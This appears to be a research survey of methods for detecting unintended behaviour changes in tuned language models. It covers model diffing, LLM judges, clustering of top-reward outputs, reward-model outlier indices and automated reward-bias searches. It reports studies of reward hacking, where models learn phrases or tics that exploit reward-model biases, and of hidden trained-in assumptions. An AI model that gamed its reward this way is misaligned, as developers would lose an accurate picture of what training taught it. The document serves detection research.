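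Only the description method showed that the tuned model's answers had become shorter. The team confirmed this by counting tokens. The tuned model's answers averaged 68.1 tokens, and the original's averaged 495.8. A script that measured length would have shown the difference at once, and it makes sense to run one first because length distorts so many other comparisons.

Manual reading could also find the harmful advice, which appeared in 3.4% of pairs. Someone reading 100 random pairs would expect to see three or four cases. None of the paper's example hypotheses applied to fewer pairs than this, so the examples provide little evidence about whether either method can find a tic that appears in one response in 500.

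### The assumption that neither method found

The hardest test used a version of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, that other researchers had trained to assume that the user is a woman without saying so. Neither method detected this assumption, but both detected that the tuned model gave shorter, less detailed answers and sometimes repeated itself. These were real side effects of the training.

Kempf and colleagues investigated whether the methods had missed the behaviour or the prompts had failed to elicit it. The model's answers to questions such as "What should I wear to a wedding?" confirmed that it had learned the assumption. But another language model rated only 57 of the 1,000 WildChat prompts as likely to elicit it.

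The team then generated 200 responses from each model to each of those 57 prompts. Less than 7% of the responses assumed a female user, with no significant difference between the models. A larger test, on 513 suitable prompts chosen from nearly 20,000, gave the same result. At that rate, fewer than four or five of the original 1,000 responses would have shown the assumption, and the untuned model would have produced about as many, so even a perfect reader of the original responses would have missed the behaviour.

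Choosing prompts more carefully might help, but someone who doesn't know what to look for can't choose them in advance. Google DeepMind's *Building and Evaluating Model Diffing Agents* describes an attempt to get around this problem with an agent based on a language model. For up to ten turns, the agent writes its own prompts, examines up to five responses from each model at a time, and uses them to decide what to ask next.

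The agent found several stylistic habits that a fixed set of prompts could easily miss. When it asked for a short story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash wrote only about men and frequently named them "Elias Thorne", while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the characters' genders and names. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite often followed its code with the exact heading "Key improvements and explanations:", while the 2.5 version did not. A name that appears only in one kind of story would be very rare in general conversation, but an agent that notices it once can ask for more stories of that kind.

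In 50 runs on the same Gemma model, however, the agent did not find the gender assumption either. Google DeepMind attributes this to the model, arguing that training had also changed it in more noticeable ways. The shorter answers and missing formatting were indeed easier to see. But a conspicuous change of format could also distract an agent from a subtler habit in a commercial release, and the developer would still want to know about the habit.

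Kempf and colleagues think a method with access to the model's internals could plausibly have found the assumption. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), who developed Activation Difference Lens, provide some support for this. They found that training on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in a model's internal activity, which show up even in the first few tokens of random text. Such a method doesn't need a prompt about weddings, though an assumption about the user may be harder to recognise than a subject such as baking.

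### Judges that contradict themselves

While investigating the Gemma model, Kempf and colleagues found that a judge could be inconsistent. Two responses advised packing modest clothing for Morocco, "especially for women", but Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled only one of them as assuming a female user. A newer judge, Gemini 3 Flash, gave a different result for which of the two models made this assumption more often in English.

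One model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions, relabelled the autoencoder's features, summarised both sets of hypotheses and then tested them. The team reduced one source of bias by randomly swapping the order of the responses. Swapping the order doesn't help if the model misinterprets the same kind of passage both when describing it and when judging it.

The judge's instructions are also poorly suited to some hypotheses. The judge must use only the texts provided, so it cannot properly check whether an answer is false. Its verdicts on invented information, which had accuracies of 71.3% for the Qwen model and 72.0% for the Gemma model, may partly reflect how suspicious an answer looks. In close cases, the instructions also favor choosing a response over answering "neither", which probably raises frequency and lowers accuracy.

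Even a fairly good judge can obscure a rare tic. Suppose a tic occurs in 1% of pairs, always in the tuned model's response, and the judge recognises it every time. If the judge also imagines the tic in 2% of the other pairs, dividing these mistakes equally between the models, the result is

frequency = 1% + 1.98% = 2.98%

accuracy = (1% + 0.99%) / 2.98% ≈ 67%.

A habit that perfectly identifies the tuned model now looks like a mediocre indicator. If the hypothesis is about a particular word, a program should count that word without using a judge.

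In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) criticise VibeCheck for lacking rigorous statistical validation and treat the judge as a noisy measuring instrument. Their judge scores one response at a time for how well it fits a hypothesis, and is not told which model wrote it. A hypothesis passes if the two models' scores differ significantly on held-out prompts, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction for the number of hypotheses.

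This guards against false alarms but doesn't make rare habits easier to find. Pope and colleagues measure the strength of a hypothesis by its AUC, the chance that a random response from one model scores higher than a random response from the other, counting ties as half. If a judge could detect a habit perfectly, the AUC would be

0.5 + (share of responses with the habit in one model − share in the other) / 2.

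A tic that rose from 0.1% to 1% of responses would have an AUC of 0.5045. In a comparison of a Llama model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, the weakest hypothesis that passed on one set of prompts had an AUC of about 0.59. Even a perfectly detectable habit would have to rise by nearly 19 percentage points to reach that. More responses would allow smaller differences to pass, but would require many more judgements.

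### Differences that leave no hypothesis

Frequency and accuracy are measured only for the hypotheses a method produces. As Kempf and colleagues point out, their evaluation can't assess whether real differences go undetected. If a method produces 30 accurate hypotheses about two Gemini releases, the list could be nearly complete or omit hundreds of rarer changes.

Researchers can estimate what a method misses by planting differences and seeing how many it finds. Pope and colleagues did this by instructing a model to adopt one of 36 personas. Their method recovered the persona in every run, even when the prompts concerned other traits. But a persona can affect every answer, which makes it much easier to detect than an occasional metaphor.

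Google DeepMind planted subtler changes that appeared only under certain conditions, such as indenting Python code differently if the prompt mentioned an animal. Its agent was generally better at identifying the change than at working out when it occurred. In the indentation example, the agent reported the new spacing but not its connection to prompts that mentioned animals. The equivalent for a verbal tic would be detecting the overuse of "goblin" but missing its link to the Nerdy prompt.

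Jiang and colleagues tested the rarest planted pattern by mixing ten texts with unusual combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, into 990 ordinary ones. Their autoencoder method recovered the combinations, but a language model that read the collection found them only when the texts were in certain orders. The result is encouraging for patterns that occur in about 1% of texts, although Croatian with many emojis is much easier to notice than a slightly overused adjective.

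Researchers could test how rare a verbal tic each method can find by randomly splitting one model's responses into two sets and inserting a word such as "goblin" naturally into 1% of one set, then repeating this with different words and rates. Without the insertions, the same split would measure false alarms, as it does for word counts. Google DeepMind ran a similar check by giving its agent two identical models and found a low rate of false reports, but Kempf and colleagues report no such test of their two methods.

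Kempf and colleagues conclude that checking important hypotheses by hand is still essential, and that neither method has been tested enough to serve as a safety audit by itself. Once a hypothesis exists, checking it is often quick. A search pattern settled the question about tables, and the judge found harmful advice in only 17 held-out pairs, which a person could read in under an hour.

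## Clustering the highest-reward outputs

Reading only the top-scoring rollouts makes a rewarded verbal tic easier to find. Clustering those rollouts could help the reader decide which ones to read first.

### From a ranking to a list of clusters

A program first ranks the rollouts by reward and takes a top slice, such as the best 1%. It embeds each response in the slice and clusters the embeddings. It then assigns all the other rollouts, and a set of outputs from the reference model, to the nearest cluster, and calculates each cluster's share of the top slice, of all rollouts and of the reference outputs. A person reads the clusters whose share of the top slice is unusually large.

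The same comparison works for a single phrase. Suppose 800 of 20,000 rollouts contain "a rich tapestry", and 60 of the top 200 do. The phrase is then

(60 / 200) / (800 / 20,000) = 30% / 4% = 7.5

times as common in the top slice as in all rollouts. If it had no connection with the reward, only about eight of the top 200 would contain it, give or take three. Put another way, 7.5% of the rollouts with the phrase reach the top 1%, compared with 0.7% of those without it. If scores follow a bell curve, a phrase that adds one standard deviation to the score would produce this gap.

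Clusters are less convenient than phrases because embeddings mostly reflect what a text is about. The top slice may divide into recipes, cover letters and Python scripts, with the phrase "a rich tapestry" scattered across all three. *Rubric Curriculum RL* describes a habit that would be even harder to find this way. Some of its models inserted odd tokens into their stories. In one opening sentence, a short string of symbols replaces a word but the rest is normal, so an embedding of the whole story would probably put it among ordinary stories. Clustering individual sentences might work better, and counting words and characters in the top slice would be simpler.

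The program should also measure the shares on new rollouts. It draws the clusters around the responses that happened to score highest, so some clusters will look over-represented in those responses by chance.

### How easy prompts can mislead

A phrase can be 7.5 times as common in the top slice even if it has no effect on the score. Suppose the 20,000 rollouts come from 200 prompts with 100 rollouts each, and ten of the prompts are so easy that they supply the whole top 200. If the phrase suits those ten prompts, the result looks like this:

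| Prompts | Rollouts | With the phrase | In the overall top 200 | With the phrase | Best rollout for each prompt | With the phrase, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 easy | 1,000 | 300 | 200 | 60 | 10 | 3 |
| 190 others | 19,000 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 190 | 5 |
| All | 20,000 | 800 | 200 | 60 | 200 | 8 |

Ranking all the rollouts together still gives 60 with the phrase. Taking the best rollout for each prompt gives about eight of 200, or 4%, which is the same as the phrase's share of all rollouts, so the apparent preference disappears.

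Reward models are another reason to compare scores within each prompt. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) applies the usual model of paired comparisons to responses to the same prompt. In this model, the preference between two responses depends only on the difference between their rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 imply a 73% preference for the first response, and so do rewards of 7 and 6. A reward model could therefore add five points to the reward of every response to one prompt and still fit its training data equally well, but those responses would then fill the top of an overall ranking.

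OpenAI's audit of the goblin rewards avoided this problem by comparing outputs from the same task. One can also subtract each prompt's average reward and divide by its standard deviation before ranking. Both approaches need enough rollouts per prompt. For example, a rare tic that adds one standard deviation to the score is about nine times as common in the top 1% as overall, but only about three times as common among the best of eight rollouts.

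Responses that contain a given phrase may also be longer or more often correct, so measuring the phrase's own effect on reward still requires scoring the same response with and without it.

### What the reward favours and what the model has learned

A large share of the top slice shows that the reward favours a phrase, or something that goes with it. Whether the model has learned to use the phrase more often is a separate question, which requires comparing its rollouts with those of the reference model or an earlier checkpoint. These invented figures show how the two can come apart:

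| Phrase | Reference outputs | All rollouts | Best rollout for each prompt | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a rich tapestry" | 4% | 4% | 30% | The reward favours it, but the model doesn't yet use it more |
| "let's unpack" | 0.5% | 4% | 4% | The model has learned it, probably from something other than this reward |
| "little goblin" | 0.5% | 4% | 30% | The model has learned it, and the reward still favours it |

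A developer who looked only at top-scoring rollouts would miss "let's unpack", and comparing token frequencies with the reference model would not reveal "a rich tapestry" until it had spread.

The highest-reward outputs become less informative as a habit spreads. If 95% of all rollouts contain a phrase, it can be at most 1.05 times as common among the best ones, however strongly the reward favours it. The preference would be much easier to see at an earlier checkpoint, when responses with and without the phrase were both common.

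Rewarding a habit does not always make it spread. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a lexical bias and a bias toward self-praise each led to reward hacking on both datasets, while two other settings produced none. Where hacking occurred, it appeared after a particular training step, after which the biased reward kept rising while a clean reward levelled off or fell. The starting point varied considerably between runs, so a developer who finds a bias in the reward still doesn't know when to expect its effects.

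*SimHack* (2026) tries to predict that timing before the main training run. It estimates how often each prompt produces each kind of behaviour, then uses a few reference runs to learn how training reinforces or suppresses each kind. It defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the sampled rollouts show it. A developer would need a much lower threshold for a verbal tic, since readers tire of a repeated phrase long before it appears in half of all answers.

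### Outliers inside a reward model

*InfoRM* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the most developed work on finding over-optimised outputs by clustering, clusters all of the tuned model's outputs rather than only the highest-reward ones. It uses a reward model's internal representation instead of a general-purpose embedding.

They train this reward model to keep only the information that helps predict human preferences. If X is the text, S the internal representation and Y the human preference, training tries to maximise

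I(S; Y) − λ × I(X; S | Y).

Here I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another, and λ sets how strongly the model discards everything else. The best-performing version represents each response as a list of 128 numbers, which is a point in 128-dimensional space.

To detect over-optimisation, Miao and colleagues compare responses from before and after reinforcement learning, with the model after supervised fine-tuning as the reference. Their Cluster Separation Index takes three steps:

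1. Cluster the tuned model's responses with DBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense groups without needing to know how many there are.
2. Measure the distance d from each cluster's centre to the nearest response from the reference model.
3. Multiply each distance by the number of responses in the cluster, and add up the results.

In symbols, CSI = Σ |Cᵢ| × dᵢ, where |Cᵢ| is the size of cluster i. For example, 1,000 responses in one cluster at a distance of 0.2 give an index of 200. If 50 of them move to a new cluster at a distance of 10, the index rises to 950 × 0.2 + 50 × 10 = 690. Because the index is a sum, it doubles if a developer samples twice as many responses. Comparisons between checkpoints therefore need equal numbers of responses.

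The index could miss rare or scattered outliers. DBSCAN doesn't assign isolated points to any cluster, and the published pseudocode appears to average all of them as though they formed one. If two groups of outliers lie on opposite sides of the reference responses, their average could fall in the middle of those responses and add almost nothing to the index.

When Miao and colleagues trained a chatbot against an ordinary reward model, the index jumped between steps 600 and 700 on a set of helpfulness prompts and stayed high. With their own reward model, it stayed much lower. On 16 datasets, they found the same link between sudden rises in the index and the appearance of outliers. They also propose stopping training automatically if the index changes by more than ten times its average change so far.

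The agreement between the index and the outliers is weak evidence, because the index measures outliers. It matters more whether the outliers were bad responses, and Miao and colleagues left that judgement to GPT-4. They instructed it to look for excessive caution, answers that missed the user's intent, and large amounts of repetitive or meaningless text. In their plots, most of the responses that GPT-4 labelled as over-optimised lie far from the reference responses. No human readers labelled the responses, so a consistent mistake by GPT-4 would have gone unnoticed.

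The method also depends on the special reward model, because outliers in an ordinary reward model's representation were often normal responses. A developer would therefore have to train a second reward model to use the index, but the monitored run could still get its rewards from a different one.

### The 2025 successor

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, drop the clustering and test each response separately. They measure how far its representation s lies from the average μ of the reference responses, using the squared Mahalanobis distance:

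D² = (s − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − μ).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the reference responses spread in each direction. A response two units from the average is unremarkable in a direction where the standard deviation is 2, but stands out where it is 0.5. If the reference responses follow a multivariate bell curve, D² has a known distribution, and the program flags any response whose distance is so large that one at least as large would occur less than 1% of the time. The new index is the share of responses flagged.

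The pattern held across 15 datasets and four language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. With an ordinary reward model, the share of flagged responses stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In a test on Llama 2 7B, GPT-4 again judged which responses were bad. Simpler measures, including the straight-line distance the earlier index used, did not clearly separate those responses from the rest.

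Miao and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the distance from the reward, as an alternative to the KL penalty. On harmlessness prompts with Llama 3 8B, GPT-4 compared a model trained with their reward model alone to one trained with an ordinary reward model and a KL penalty. It preferred the first in 25.1% of comparisons and the second in 27.3%. When the distance penalty was added to the first, the figures were 42.1% and 18.8%. These results support the penalty as a remedy, but provide little evidence of how accurately the index identifies individual responses.

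Neither paper tested for verbal tics. A stray "goblin" doesn't make any single answer overcautious or repetitive, so GPT-4's instructions would not cover it. The reward model's representation may not register the word either, because training discards details that don't help predict human preferences. Two answers that differ only in a harmless metaphor could have almost the same representation.

Rare tics are also hard to detect. Among 1,000 responses, the 1% threshold should flag about ten by chance, give or take three, and a tic in 0.5% of responses would add at most five more. The flags also don't show what the outliers have in common, so someone still has to read them to find out.

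### Automated searches for reward-model biases

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) look for patterns that people can read and test. They studied Skywork-V2-8B, an open reward model that led a standard benchmark at the time. Their method needs only the reward model's scores and doesn't involve training a language model against it.

For each prompt, a language model is given several responses and their rewards, and proposes features that are more common in the higher-scoring ones. Another step groups similar proposals. Wang and colleagues found that a language model grouped about 28 proposals more accurately than embeddings did.

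The program then has a language model rewrite each response in two versions that differ as little as possible except for the feature. This is the direct test that a comparison of shares can't provide. The strength of the bias is

average of (reward with the feature − reward without it).

A feature counts as a bias if this average is above zero and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judge, prefers the version with the feature less than half the time. The program keeps the best candidates, asks for variations on them and repeats the process. Candidates must then pass on held-out prompts with three different rewriting models. Finally, the researchers remove duplicates and features that people wouldn't find undesirable.

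This left 17 candidates from seven of the 20 topics they tried. On a further set of unseen prompts, ten of the 17 (59%) passed a stricter test for both the reward model and the judge. Thirteen passed for the reward model alone. Some of the candidates are close to verbal tics:

| Feature | Topic | Reward model favours it | Judge disfavours it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with "As an AI, I provide objective analysis without personal or political bias" | Political opinions | Confirmed | Confirmed |
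| Puts three spaces between words | Political opinions | Confirmed | Confirmed |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | Python debugging | Confirmed | Not confirmed |
| Adds a "Notes:" section to each docstring | Python debugging | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

The reward model favoured "Hope this helps!", but the phrase didn't count as a confirmed bias because the judge didn't clearly object to it. The phrase is harmless once but annoying when it ends every answer, and a judge that sees one pair of responses at a time can't detect that repetition. Someone looking for tics should therefore keep the 13 features that the reward model favoured and decide separately which would be tiresome if they became common.

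The search found triple spacing partly by luck. One of the sampled responses contained a typo, which led to a candidate about spelling mistakes. The reward model gave lower scores to spelling mistakes and repeated words, but a later variation on extra spaces raised the reward. Clustering top-scoring responses would probably never have found this, because models hardly ever write that way. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues caution that a language model trained on these rewards may never learn some of the biases they found.

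The topic of the prompts also makes a large difference. Adding a list changed the reward by an average of 0.02 across 512 varied prompts, but by 2.30 across 64 requests for how-to guides. Pooling all topics would have made it look as if lists had no effect on the reward.

To estimate what their search misses, Wang and colleagues planted preferences for section headers, lists and openings such as "Sure". The first step was most likely to propose the planted feature when many of the sampled responses had it and many didn't. Each test had only ten trials, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the result suggests that this step would have difficulty finding a phrase that appears in one response out of 500.

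Other searches have found similar biases. *RewardExplainer* (2026) used 50 pairs of responses scored by another open reward model to identify six likely biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and for polished or prestigious language. This count isn't comparable to Wang and colleagues' ten of 17, because the process merged similar candidates as well as rejecting weak ones. Further training against such biases made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues and largely preserved their general accuracy.

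*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models systematically favour or penalise text that resembles the style of particular language models. This would complicate a search for one faulty phrase. If a reward model favours a certain model's style, dozens of that model's habits could be over-represented together in the highest-reward outputs, and removing any one of them would leave the preference intact.

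*Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) uses the reward model to find examples it scores wrongly, again without a list of suspect features. Individual failures can help retrain a reward model, but a developer looking for a tic would still have to work out what the examples have in common.

### The missing comparison with human readers

No published study seems to test whether clustering top-reward text finds verbal habits as well as human readers do. The closest benchmarks test how well language models detect reward hacking. *RH-Detect* (2026) combines material from eleven public datasets for this purpose, but it doesn't show whether a list of clusters helps anyone find an overused phrase.

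*Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) offers some support for examining outputs in groups. GPT-5.2, the best model overall, detected only 45% of reward hacks when it saw one sample at a time. Models became about 35% better at identifying the kind of hack when they could compare five samples. Comparing samples may also help identify verbal tics, but the benchmark covers only code.

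It would be fairly easy to test directly whether clustering helps readers find stylistic habits. Researchers could insert a dozen phrases into a set of rollouts at different rates and raise the rewards of responses that contain some of them. One group of readers would get the top-scoring responses in random order, a second would get the same responses sorted into clusters, and a third would get a ranked list of over-represented words and phrases. The researchers could give each group the same amount of time, then count how many planted phrases it found and how many phrases it wrongly reported. The third group is important because a simple count might work better than clustering for habits with fixed wording.
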